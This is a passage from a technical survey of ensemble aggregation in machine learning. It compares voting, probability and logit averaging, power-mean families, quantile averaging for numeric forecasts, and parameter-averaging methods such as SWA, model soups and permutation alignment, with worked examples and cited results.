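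A vote ignores confidence, so an overconfident member has no more influence than any other. However, vote shares are poor probabilities. In the running example from the first section, one member gives the highest probability to A and two give it to B, so the vote shares are (1/3, 2/3, 0). If the true class is C, the log loss of that forecast is infinite, even though every member gave C a probability of at least 5%.

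Voting also strengthens the majority's tendency on each input, whether that tendency is right or wrong. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiment, 60.7% of the networks classified one image correctly, and only 36.2% classified another correctly. Among three such networks drawn at random, at least two are right with probability 0.66 on the first image and 0.30 on the second. With more voters, the first probability rises and the second falls. An ensemble therefore gains accuracy on inputs that most training runs get right, but it can lose accuracy on inputs where most runs make the same mistake.

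### Logit averaging is a geometric mean

Write $z_{m,k}$ for member m's logit for class k and $p_m(k)$ for its probability. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

$$\ln p_m(k)=z_{m,k}-\ln\sum_j e^{z_{m,j}}$$

The last term is the same for every class. The mean logit $\bar z_k$ therefore equals the mean of the log probabilities plus a constant, and the softmax ignores constants. Hence

$$p_{\log}(k)=\frac{e^{\bar z_k}}{\sum_j e^{\bar z_j}}=\frac1Z\prod_{m=1}^{M}p_m(k)^{1/M},\qquad Z=\sum_j\prod_{m=1}^{M}p_m(j)^{1/M}$$

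This is the geometric mean of the members' probabilities, divided by Z so that the result sums to 1.

In the running example, the members' probabilities for A are 0.90, 0.40 and 0.30, and the cube root of their product is 0.476. For B and C it is 0.255 and 0.063. Dividing each by their sum, Z = 0.794, gives (0.60, 0.32, 0.08). The probability average was (0.533, 0.400, 0.067). Both averages rank A first, but the logit average gives it a higher probability, mainly because member 1 gives B only 0.05 and one small factor greatly reduces a product.

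The difference is clearer if member 1 lowers B's probability from 0.05 to 0.0001 and moves the removed probability to A. B's probability average then falls only from 0.400 to 0.383, but its logit average falls from 0.32 to 0.06, even though the other two members still rank B first.

People who choose logit averaging often want this sensitivity. *HEDGE* (2026), which combines five detectors of AI-generated images, averages logits because the softmax squeezes large differences in logits into probabilities that are all close to 0 or 1. With two classes, logit gaps of 5 and 10 become probabilities of 0.993 and 0.99995. If a second member has a gap of −6, or a probability of 0.002, averaging probabilities gives about 0.50 in both cases. Averaging logits gives 0.38 when the first member's gap is 5 and 0.88 when it is 10. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the larger gap reflects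 better evidence or just a network that tends to produce large logits.

### What each average minimises

Each of the two averages gives the forecast closest to the members under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p(k)\ln\frac{p(k)}{q(k)}$, but they use the divergence in opposite directions.

The probability average $\bar p$ is the forecast q that minimises the mean of $\mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,q)$ over the members. Only one term of that mean, $-\sum_k \bar p(k)\ln q(k)$, depends on q. This term is the expected log loss of q when the labels follow $\bar p$, and because log loss is a proper scoring rule, $q=\bar p$ minimises it.

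The logit average minimises the mean of $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_m)$. Collecting terms gives

$$\frac1M\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_m)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\log})-\ln Z$$

The first term on the right is zero when $q=p_{\log}$ and positive otherwise.

The direction of the KL divergence determines which classes the combined forecast keeps. $\mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,q)$ is infinite if q gives zero probability to a class that has positive probability under member m, so the minimising forecast must keep every class that has positive probability under any member. $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_m)$ is infinite if q gives positive probability to a class that has zero probability under member m, so the minimising forecast must drop that class. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, compare the two forecasts to a logical OR and a logical AND. Majority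 voting minimises a cruder measure, the number of members whose top choice differs from the chosen class.

Which behavior is better depends on what the members have learned. If only one member has learned to recognise a rare disease, it is useful for the average to still give the disease some probability. The veto is useful when only one member has learned what rules the disease out.

The two averages also differ in how they handle merged classes. If we merge B and C in the running example into a single class, "not A", the probability average for A stays at 0.533, because it depends only on the members' probabilities for A, but the logit average for A falls from 0.60 to 0.58. Logit averaging, however, gives the same forecast whether we update on new evidence before or after averaging, where updating means multiplying the probabilities by the same likelihoods for every member and renormalising,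 as Bayes' theorem requires. Probability averaging lacks this property. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, list both properties among the classical reasons for preferring one rule or the other.

### Matching the average to the score

Neyman and Roughgarden's own contribution is to link probability averaging to the Brier score and logit averaging to log loss. In the previous section, averaging probabilities lowered the Brier score by 0.131 whichever class was true. Logit averaging has a loss of $-\frac1M\sum_m\ln p_m(k)+\ln Z$ on class k, which is lower than the members' mean log loss by $-\ln Z$ for every class. The gains in the running example are as follows.

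| True class | Members' mean log loss | Gain from probability averaging | Gain from logit averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.742 | 0.113 | 0.231 |
| B | 1.368 | 0.452 | 0.231 |
| C | 2.765 | 0.057 | 0.231 |

Neyman and Roughgarden describe a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject and hires experts. The forecaster earns the log score of the final forecast and pays each expert a share of the log score of that expert's forecast. If the forecaster reports the logit average, the profit is the same whichever class is true, 0.231 here. Any other forecast gives some class a lower probability than the logit average does, and earns less if that class is true. The logit average therefore guarantees the highest minimum profit.

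The worst case may not be the right criterion, though. If the labels follow the probability average, probability averaging has an expected gain of 0.245, against 0.231 for logit averaging. So the argument for logit averaging under log loss is strongest when someone has no idea which class is likely, and someone with a trained ensemble usually has some idea.

Averaging logits can give a worse Brier score than the members' mean score. Suppose two members give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, with 90% and 99.9% confidence. Their mean Brier score is 1.808. The probability average scores 1.803, slightly better, but the logit average is 98.96% confident in the wrong answer and scores 1.958. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that the Brier score is not convex in the logit, so the usual proof that averaging helps does not apply. It still uses logit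 averaging to merge repeated forecasts from a language model, because the merged forecast stays further from 50% when the trials agree and a failed trial does less damage. If four trials give 95% and a fifth fails and defaults to 50%, the logit average is 91% and the probability average is 86%. However, logit averaging did not consistently do better in the paper's tests.

### A family of averages, and a guarantee

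Probability and logit averaging belong to one family. For any order r other than zero, Razafindralambo and colleagues define

$$G_r(k)=\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(k)^r\Big)^{1/r},\qquad p_r(k)=\frac{G_r(k)}{Z_r},\qquad Z_r=\sum_jG_r(j)$$

The members' probabilities for each class can be combined with a power mean with exponent r, then renormalised across classes. At r = 1 this is the probability average. As r approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is equivalent to averaging the logits. At r = −1 it is the harmonic mean. For very large r, the mean approaches the highest probability that any member gives to each class, and for very negative r it approaches the lowest.

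They prove for every r from 0 to 1 what the previous section showed for probability averaging alone. For any label y, the log loss of $p_r$ is never higher than the members' mean log loss:

$$-\ln p_r(y)\;\le\;-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln p_m(y)$$

The proof assumes that all the probabilities are positive and uses one classical fact, that $G_r$ never decreases as r grows.

1. Since r is at least 0, $G_r(y)$ is at least the geometric mean $G_0(y)$. Taking logarithms, $\ln G_r(y)\ge\frac1M\sum_m\ln p_m(y)$.
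2. Since r is at most 1, $G_r(j)$ is at most the ordinary mean $G_1(j)$ for every class j. The ordinary means sum to 1, so $Z_r\le1$ and $-\ln Z_r\ge0$.
3. By definition $\ln p_r(y)=\ln G_r(y)-\ln Z_r$. The first term is at least the members' mean log probability, and subtracting $\ln Z_r$ can only add to it.

The inequality holds on every data point, whether the members are good or bad, and requires no assumption about where the labels come from.

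As with squared error, the guarantee is relative to the members' mean loss, so the best member can still have a lower loss than either average. The guarantee also doesn't cover accuracy. In the running example, if the truth is B, both averages are wrong even though two of the three members are right.

The guarantee also allows a very large difference between the two averages. Suppose two members give the true class of a two-class problem probabilities of 0.9 and 0.000001. Their mean log loss is 6.96. The logit average has a loss of 5.81, which satisfies the guarantee, but the probability average has a loss of only 0.80. As with sequence-level averaging, the probability average's loss can exceed the best member's by at most ln M (0.69 here), because the average contains at least 1/M of the best member's probability. Logit averaging has no such limit, so one member's mistake can increase the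 loss by any amount.

Outside the range from 0 to 1, one of the first two steps breaks. Razafindralambo and colleagues give a small example for each extreme.

- Lowest probability (r = −∞). Two members give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.01, 0.99), and the first class is true. The minimum is (0.01, 0.1), which renormalises to (0.09, 0.91). The log loss is 2.40, against a mean of 2.36 for the members.
- Highest probability (r = +∞). Two members give (0.9, 0.03, 0.07) and (0.9, 0.07, 0.03), and the first class is true. The maximum is (0.9, 0.07, 0.07), which renormalises to about (0.865, 0.067, 0.067). The log loss is 0.145, against 0.105 for each member.

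Negative orders fail where the members disagree strongly, because one low probability outweighs all the others. Orders above 1 fail where the members agree on the true class but differ on the other classes, because renormalising then gives those other classes too much probability. Two bell curves of equal width, centred at −m and m, show that every order outside the range from 0 to 1 can fail. Every order above 1 fails at 0, where the curves cross, and every negative order fails at m once the curves are far enough apart.

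A failure at some points does not necessarily make the average loss worse, so experiments are needed to determine whether these orders are bad in practice.

### Which order works best in practice

Razafindralambo and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks that differed in their random initialization and data order, and repeated each experiment with five separate ensembles. They used three classification tasks: CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), DermaMNIST (images of skin lesions in seven classes) and IMDb (film reviews classed as positive or negative).

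| Task | Order with the lowest log loss |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | about 1.2 to 1.6 |
| DermaMNIST | about 0.3 to 0.5 |
| IMDb | about 0.6 to 1 |

On all three tasks the loss followed a U-shaped curve as the order changed, and every order from 0 to 1 beat the individual networks. Taking the lowest probability was worse than using a single network, most clearly on CIFAR-100, where the networks can disagree over 100 classes. Taking the highest probability did about as badly as a single network on DermaMNIST.

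On CIFAR-100, the best order lies outside the guaranteed range. The theorem covers the orders that never do worse than the mean member, but an order outside that range can still have a lower average loss. The counterexample for high orders needs members that agree almost exactly on the true class while differing on the others, and independently trained networks rarely do this. Razafindralambo and colleagues saw the failure only after constructing such members. They copied one trained network and added small random perturbations to the logits of every class except the true one, which made taking the highest probability the worst rule.

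Neither probability averaging nor logit averaging was best on every task. Probability averaging did worse on DermaMNIST, where about two thirds of the images show the same benign condition. This fits an earlier comparison by Buchanan, Pleiss and Cunningham (2023), which Razafindralambo and colleagues cite as favoring logit averaging when some classes are rare, but three tasks are too few to confirm that pattern. The best orders also come from curves drawn on the test data. Anyone tuning the order would have to choose it on separate validation data and would probably gain a little less.

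### Training on the average

The term $-\ln Z$ is the mean of $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\log}\,\|\,p_m)$ over the members, so it measures how far they lie from their logit average. The loss of the logit average is therefore the members' mean loss minus this measure of diversity, a result that *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) credits to Heskes. The squared-error decomposition has the same form.

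The formula implies that training all the members together on the loss of their average would reward diversity directly. According to the same paper, Jeffares and colleagues found in 2023 that this consistently fails for deep ensembles. The method does work in the paper's own experiment, which averages logits over several trials while training a decoder of speech from non-invasive brain recordings, although the predictions for single trials become too extreme. The paper therefore attributes the earlier failure to the networks or the tasks rather than to the joint loss itself.

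### Members trained on different kinds of data

Most comparisons use members that differ only by chance. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, Burenko and Vetrov (2026) instead trained each member on one kind of input, such as the sound or the picture of a video. On CREMA-D, a set of clips in which actors express emotions, two sound networks together reached 58.2% accuracy and two picture networks reached 62.8%. One sound network and one picture network, with their logits averaged, reached 71.1%.

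Averaging logits gave the highest accuracy at every ensemble size from two to eight members, and plain probability averaging gave the lowest. Burenko and Vetrov also calibrated the members first, fitting one temperature for the sound networks and another for the picture networks on validation data. Averaging the calibrated probabilities gave an accuracy between the other two. At least part of the gap therefore came from differences in the scale of the members' confidence, which probability averaging handles badly.

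They attribute this to a network's tendency to be much more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. If the sound is uninformative, the sound network has small logits, and the picture network's large logits decide the answer. This works only if large logits go with correct answers. Their calibration results fit this explanation. On pairs of ImageNet photographs, two-member logit averages had an expected calibration error of 0.02 to 0.03, against 0.12 to 0.22 for probability averages. But on CREMA-D, with very badly calibrated picture networks trained on a third of the data, the order reversed, with 0.26 for logit averaging and 0.13 for probability averaging.

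Calibrating the members before averaging their probabilities can also change the predicted class, as *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out, whereas applying a temperature after averaging cannot. In the running example, tripling every member's logits changes the top class of the probability average from A, at 0.53, to B, at 0.54. As the factor grows, each member puts nearly all its probability on its top class, and the probability average approaches the majority vote. With logit averaging, the predicted class does not change if all members share the same factor.

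Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, similarly conclude from the literature that probability averaging works well for confident, well-calibrated members, and that logit averaging often gives sharper and more accurate predictions. That seems a fair default, though the evidence for logit averaging is clearest when members have different inputs and much weaker for ordinary deep ensembles.

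### When the target is a number

If the target is a number, such as tomorrow's wind speed, each member's prediction is a curve. Suppose member m predicts a distribution with mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$. Probability averaging takes the mean of the members' densities, or equivalently of their distribution functions, where $F_m(z)$ is the probability that the number is at most z. The result is a mixture. Its mean is $\bar\mu=\frac1M\sum_m\mu_m$, and its variance is

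$$\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2+\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

The mean of $y^2$ under member m is $\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2$. Averaging this over the members and subtracting $\bar\mu^2$ gives the variance above. Its first term is the average noise variance the members predict, and its second term measures how much their predicted means differ.

The main alternative is to average quantiles. Member m's quantile $Q_m(p)$ is the value that the number stays below with probability p, according to that member. The combined distribution's quantile at each p is the average $\frac1M\sum_mQ_m(p)$. On a graph of the members' distribution functions, this averages the curves horizontally, whereas averaging the distribution functions averages them vertically. If each member predicts a bell curve with mean $\mu_m$ and standard deviation $\sigma_m$, then $Q_m(p)=\mu_m+\sigma_m\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the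 quantile function of the standard bell curve. The quantile average is therefore also a bell curve, with mean $\bar\mu$ and standard deviation $\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m$.

The geometric mean of bell curves is also a bell curve. Its precision (one over the variance) is the average of the members' precisions, and its mean is weighted towards the more precise members. The three rules compare as follows for two members with means of 7 and 10.

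| | Both standard deviations 1 | Standard deviations 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | mean 8.5, s.d. 1.80 | mean 8.5, s.d. 2.69 |
| Quantile average | mean 8.5, s.d. 1.00 | mean 8.5, s.d. 2.00 |
| Geometric mean | mean 8.5, s.d. 1.00 | mean 7.3, s.d. 1.34 |

The mixture and the quantile average always have the same mean, and the quantile average never has the larger variance. It leaves out the members' disagreement about the mean. In the first column, the mixture has two peaks, near 7 and 10, while the quantile average has one peak at 8.5. Both members and the mixture give the range from 8 to 9 a probability of 0.14, but the quantile average gives it 0.38. This higher probability makes sense if the members are noisy estimates of one bell curve somewhere between them, but it is a serious error if one member is right and the other is wrong.

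*Barycentric model aggregation in the Wasserstein space of distributions* (2025) notes that, for distributions of a single number, quantile averaging minimises the mean squared Wasserstein distance to the members. This distance is the root mean square gap between two distributions' quantiles. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) averages along slanted lines, a compromise whose extremes are the horizontal and vertical averages. The tails can resemble one extreme and the center the other. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) describes other compromises, which form the mixture and then transform its distribution function.

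Many people choose between the two averages without noticing. Averaging the networks' outputs gives the quantile average if each network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve, and the mixture if each outputs probabilities for a fixed set of bins.

### Mixtures and quantile averages in tests

The usual score for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better. For a forecast F and an outcome y it is

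$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1[y\le z]\big)^2\,dz$$

The CRPS integrates a squared error over all thresholds z, so by the squared-error decomposition the mixture never scores worse than the members' average score. Quantile averaging has the same guarantee because the CRPS is also an integral of a convex loss over quantile levels, so the theory gives no reason to prefer either rule.

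In *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*, Schulz and Lerch (2022) compared the mixture with quantile averaging on simulated data and on forecasts of wind gusts in Germany. In a simulation with bell-shaped noise, networks that output bell curves were already well calibrated. Quantile averaging closed up to 12.5% of the gap between the average member and the ideal forecast, and the mixture closed at most 2.5%. In a second simulation, the noise was skewed, so no bell curve could match it, and the mixture did better for the same type of network. On the wind gusts, the mixture improved the CRPS by up to 1.6%, and quantile averaging by more. Schulz and Lerch concluded that quantile averaging is often superior.

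A later and much larger version of the study, *Aggregating Distribution Forecasts from Deep Ensembles* (Schulz, Köhler and Lerch, 2026), qualifies this. It used twelve datasets, three types of network and seven ways of making the members, including separate random starts, dropout and Bayesian networks. Without fitted corrections, the two rules won about equally often for networks that output bell curves or smooth quantile functions. For networks that output bin probabilities, quantile averaging won about three times in four. It also won more often on larger datasets.

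The better method depended mostly on whether the members were overconfident. The mixture's extra width helped when their distributions were too narrow, but quantile averaging was better when they were calibrated or too wide. With networks trained on resampled versions of a dataset of only 506 house prices, bell-curve members were strongly overconfident. The mixture was calibrated, while quantile averaging corrected only a little of the overconfidence. With Bayesian networks on a dataset of 8,192 cases, bell-curve members were less overconfident, so the mixture became underconfident and quantile averaging was roughly calibrated.

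Schulz and colleagues also found that two members gave almost half of the best improvement they saw and eight gave about 90%, so they recommend around ten. They argue for quantile averaging only when the members share a design and training data. If the members come from different models or use different inputs, their disagreement may reflect distinct scenarios, which a mixture with several peaks can represent.

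## Averaging the members' parameters into one network

Every rule in the last section has to run all the members on each input. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) timed fine-tuned language models and found that methods that average ten sampled networks were much slower than a single network. Peak memory hardly changed, because the samples ran one after another. Parameter averaging avoids the delay, since it leaves only one network to run.

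Averaging the members' parameters gives a different predictor from averaging their predictions, because a neural network is not linear in its parameters. Averaged predictions are guaranteed to have a loss no higher than the members' average, but this guarantee does not apply to averaged parameters.

### Members that lie close together

Write each member's parameters as $\theta_m=\bar\theta+\delta_m$, where $\bar\theta$ is the mean, so that the deviations $\delta_m$ sum to zero. Expanding the probability of some class y around $\bar\theta$ gives

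$$p(y\mid x,\theta_m)\approx p(y\mid x,\bar\theta)+g^\top\delta_m+\tfrac12\,\delta_m^\top H\,\delta_m$$

where g is the vector of first derivatives and H the matrix of second derivatives. Averaging over the members removes the middle term:

$$\frac1M\sum_m p(y\mid x,\theta_m)-p(y\mid x,\bar\theta)\approx\frac1{2M}\sum_m\delta_m^\top H\,\delta_m$$

The gap between the members' average prediction and the prediction of the network with their average parameters shrinks with the square of the distance between the members. Take a two-class network with a single parameter θ that gives class A the probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. For members at θ = 1 and θ = 3, the mean probability is 0.842, while the network at the mean, θ = 2, gives 0.881. For members at 1.9 and 2.1, a tenth as far apart, the gap falls from 0.039 to 0.0004.

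The logit in this example is linear in θ, so averaging the parameters gives exactly the same result as averaging the logits. In a real network, the two results are approximately the same if the logits are nearly linear in θ over the range that the members span. Parameter averaging then does not reduce confidence the way averaging probabilities does.

### Averages along one training run, and after fine-tuning

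The easiest way to get members that lie close together is to save them from one training run. According to *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025), the idea of averaging the successive parameter settings of a random search goes back to Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, turned it into a recipe for deep networks called stochastic weight averaging (SWA):

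1. Train the network as usual, for all or about three quarters of the normal time.
2. Keep training with a learning rate (the size of the steps) that stays high, or that falls and jumps back up in cycles.
3. Save the parameters after each epoch (a pass through the training data) or at the end of each cycle, and take their plain mean.
4. If the network uses batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network using statistics of the data, make one more pass over the training data to compute those statistics for the averaged network.

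Izmailov and colleagues found that training moves around the edge of a region of good networks, while the average of the parameters it passes through lies near the center. The averaged network often had slightly worse training loss than an ordinary network but better test accuracy. For one standard network on ImageNet, ten epochs of stochastic weight averaging (SWA) improved test accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Some of this gain may have little to do with ensembles, since *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* suggests that averaging reduces the noise of the last training steps, much as lowering the learning rate would.

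Model soups extend parameter averaging to networks from separate training runs. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP, a pretrained image model, 72 times on ImageNet with different training settings. Networks that start from the same pretrained parameters tend to end up in the same basin, so their average can work. A uniform soup averages all the fine-tuned networks. A greedy soup starts with the network that has the best validation accuracy, tries adding the others in descending order of accuracy, and keeps each one only if the average's validation accuracy does not fall.

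| | Accuracy on ImageNet | Mean accuracy on five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Logit average | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Greedy logit average | 81.90% | 49.44% |

On ImageNet, the greedy soup gains 0.65 points over the best single network. The greedy logit average gains 1.52 points but takes many times as much compute to run. On the shifted test sets, such as sketches or unusual views of objects, the soups do as well as the logit averages or better. The uniform soup is worse than the best single network on ImageNet, presumably because a few of the 72 settings produced poor networks or networks in another basin.

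Wortsman and colleagues also compared the soup with the logit average on pairs of networks. After training with small learning rates, the two had similar but mediocre accuracy. This fits the expansion above, since members that are very close together give similar predictions under any rule, and combining them gains little. Moderate rates were best for both methods, and at high rates the soup fell behind. They relate the gap in loss between the soup and the logit average to the confidence of the predictions and the curvature of the loss along the line between the networks. People have since merged other kinds of fine-tuned networks in this way, including the reward models that score a language model's answers during training.

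### The posterior-mean network

In a variational approximation with one bell curve per parameter, parameter i has mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The posterior-mean network sets every parameter to its mean. Averaging the parameters of an unlimited number of draws would produce the same network. For independent parameters, the expansion gives a difference of about $\tfrac12\sum_i\sigma_i^2\,\partial^2p/\partial\theta_i^2$ between the average of the predictions and the mean network's prediction, so the difference depends on how much noise the approximation puts on parameters along which the prediction curves strongly.

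Fine-tuned language models provide the best recent comparisons. Most of them use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained parameters and trains a small correction to some of the layers, so the approximate posterior covers only the correction. *BLoB* (2024) learns the means and standard deviations of half of the correction's parameters by gradient descent. *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) replaces the usual optimiser, AdamW, with IVON, which learns means and standard deviations with nearly the same amount of computation as ordinary training. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) repeats the comparison on a newer model. All three papers use the same six sets of commonsense questions. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the mean network and the second is for the average of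 ten sampled networks' predictions.

| Method and model | Accuracy (%) | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVON, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 78.9 / 77.8 | 1.60 / 1.11 | 0.172 / 0.106 |
| SWA, Llama 2 (7 billion) | 77.2 / 77.2 | 0.73 / 0.60 | 0.131 / 0.081 |
| BLoB, Llama 2 (7 billion) | 78.7 / 77.6 | 0.69 / 0.53 | 0.121 / 0.051 |
| IVON, Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 80.8 / 80.7 | 0.80 / 0.65 | 0.133 / 0.101 |
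| BLoB, Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 80.1 / 78.4 | 0.65 / 0.52 | 0.109 / 0.054 |

For SWA, the samples come from a bell curve fitted around the averaged parameters, a method called SWAG. In every row, averaging predictions lowers the log loss and the calibration error, while accuracy stays the same or falls by up to 1.7 points.

Much of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning is already present in the mean network. On Llama 3.2, AdamW has an accuracy of 79.5%, a log loss of 1.74 and a calibration error of 0.187. Training with IVON and using only the mean lowers the log loss to 0.80, and the ten samples take it from there to 0.65. So the noise during training seems to help more than the averaging afterwards, at least by this measure. (The IVON results on Llama 3.2 also benefit from setting the most uncertain tenth of the correction's parameters to zero.)

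Too few samples may explain part of the lost accuracy. In *BLoB*, the mean accuracy over the six datasets was 76.6% with five samples and 77.6% with ten. The amount of noise also matters. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) keeps BLoB's means, discards its standard deviations, and searches for the largest noise level that leaves the loss on the training data almost unchanged. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, averaging ten samples then reduced the log loss from 0.49 to 0.39 and the calibration error from 0.091 to 0.044. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, one of the datasets, rose from 82.6% to 83.3%. Less noise may also help with IVON, though the measured differences are small enough to be due to chance. On college-level science questions unlike the training data, Cong and colleagues measured an accuracy of 42.4% with the mean, 41.8% with samples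 at the full variance and 42.9% with samples at a fifth of it.

It would be fairer to compare the sampled average with a mean network, or any single network, that has a fitted temperature, but the table includes no such comparison. Samplawski and colleagues tested an ordinary fine-tuned network with temperature scaling. On OpenBookQA, one of the six standard datasets, it was competitive with BLoB and the training-free method on all their measures of uncertainty, for models of several sizes. On another of the datasets, the sampling methods beat plain fine-tuning when training examples were scarce, but the difference disappeared as the training set grew. The sampling methods also did better than the scaled network when the model's uncertainty was used to choose which examples to label next. If the only goal is calibration on familiar data, ten runs per answer don't seem worth the extra computation.

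When the model writes out a solution, one can generate whole answers with each of several members and then vote across all the answers. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, Cong and colleagues compared 32 answers from the mean network with eight answers from each of four sampled networks. The vote was correct on 68.3% of problems for the mean network and 68.7% for the sampled networks, compared with 66.9% for AdamW. The advantage of using several networks grew with the number of answers, up to 512.

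### Two copies of one function whose average is zero

So far the members have shared a starting point or a posterior with one peak. Members trained from separate random starts are a different matter. ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with two hidden units can use it to compute

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=x$$

The first unit multiplies its input by 1 and its output by 1, and the second multiplies both by −1. Swapping the two units changes the order of the terms but not the function:

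| | Input parameters | Output parameters | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | x |
| Version 2, units swapped | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | x |
| Mean of the parameters | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Both members predict perfectly. For x = 3, each outputs 3, and so does the average of their predictions, but the network with their average parameters outputs 0 for every x.

Moving in a straight line from version 1 to version 2 shows how this happens. A fraction λ of the way along, all four parameters have shrunk by the factor 1 − 2λ, and the network computes $(1-2\lambda)^2x$. The squared error is zero at both ends and rises to $x^2$ in the middle. Researchers call such a hump a loss barrier and define it as

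$$B=\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Big\{L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_a+\lambda\theta_b\big)-\big[(1-\lambda)L(\theta_a)+\lambda L(\theta_b)\big]\Big\}$$

where L is the loss. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier between them is close to zero, so that every network on the line does about as well as its ends.

Swapping the units of version 2 back makes the two versions in the example identical. Permutation alignment does this for real networks by reordering one network's hidden units, layer by layer, to match the other's. Even a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, so a program has to search for a good one. The usual method, weight matching, looks for the order that brings the two parameter vectors as close together as possible. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) used alignment to reduce the barrier to zero between two wide, independently trained networks on CIFAR-10. A barrier remained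 between networks of ordinary width, either because the search missed good orders or because these networks differ in ways that reordering cannot undo.

Kiss and colleagues compared merged networks with averaged predictions, using 50 aligned pairs of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, at 16 times its normal width. For each rule, they chose the mixing proportion by accuracy on validation data.

| | Accuracy | Log loss | Calibration error |
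|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 94.96% | 0.235 | 0.033 |
| Parameter average | 95.16% | 0.222 | 0.031 |
| Logit average | 95.79% | 0.185 | 0.026 |
| Probability average | 95.74% | 0.167 | 0.015 |

The parameter average gets about a quarter of the logit average's gain in accuracy and hardly improves calibration. The best mix of the two networks is usually uneven. Accuracy peaked roughly 10% of the way from one network to the other and fell towards the midpoint. A similar step in a random direction brought no gain, so the other network does contribute to the improvement. For networks from epoch 60 of 250, the parameter average got about half of the logit average's gain in accuracy, and the two averages had nearly the same calibration error. Kiss and colleagues reached the highest accuracy, 95.85%, by averaging the logits of a merged network with those of one of the originals, but this requires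 running two networks instead of one.

### Wide networks without alignment

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged the parameters of wide networks without first reordering neurons to align them. Accuracy rose steadily with width until it was close to that of the originals. For ResNet-20 at 32 times normal width, the midpoint lost 2.7 points of accuracy without alignment and 5.1 with it. With only three merges and large variation among them, this does not show that alignment does harm. It does show that alignment was unnecessary, whereas many researchers had assumed that width helps because it offers more ways to order the neurons.

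A variant of the small example, with four hidden units, shows why width can help. Version 1 computes x with the first two units and leaves the others at zero, and version 2 does the reverse. Averaging their parameters makes all four units active, with parameters half the size. Each pair then contributes x/4, so the output is x/2, which has the right shape but is too small.

Ito and colleagues find the same pattern in wide networks. With a share λ for network a, the output of layer ℓ in the merged network is approximately

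$$f_\ell(x;\lambda\theta_a+(1-\lambda)\theta_b)=\lambda^\ell f_\ell(x;\theta_a)+(1-\lambda)^\ell f_\ell(x;\theta_b)$$

At the last layer this is a logit average, apart from its scale. Halving the parameters in each of L layers shrinks the logits by a factor of $2^L$ relative to the sum of the originals, which leaves the predicted class unchanged but makes the confidence much too low. A fitted temperature corrects this, and the loss barriers are near zero only after that correction. Away from the midpoint, the formula also weights the two networks' logits very unevenly. In a 20-layer network, mixing the parameters 45 to 55 mixes the logits about 2 to 98.

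The pattern requires each network's parameters to barely respond to the other network's internal signals, as with the separate pairs of units in the example. Ito and colleagues attribute this to parameter matrices that use only a few of the available directions. When they weakened weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, the matrices used more directions and the merged networks stopped working.

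### Connected means without connected predictions

If width connects ordinary networks, it might also connect Bayesian ones. Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, tested this with ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, at 1, 8, 16 and 32 times normal width. At each width they trained six variational posteriors from different random seeds and formed three pairs. Between the two posteriors of a pair they drew a straight line, without alignment, mixing the means and the standard deviations in the same proportion:

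$$\mu_\tau=(1-\tau)\mu_a+\tau\mu_b,\qquad\sigma_\tau=(1-\tau)\sigma_a+\tau\sigma_b$$

At 25 points on the line, they evaluated the mean network, with parameters $\mu_\tau$, and the average of the predictions of 128 networks drawn around it. They fitted a separate temperature for each predictor at every point before comparing the barriers. The second predictor shows the effect of merging two Bayesian networks into one and then sampling from the result. This differs from averaging the predictions of the two original posteriors, which doesn't use the line and would avoid the problems described next.

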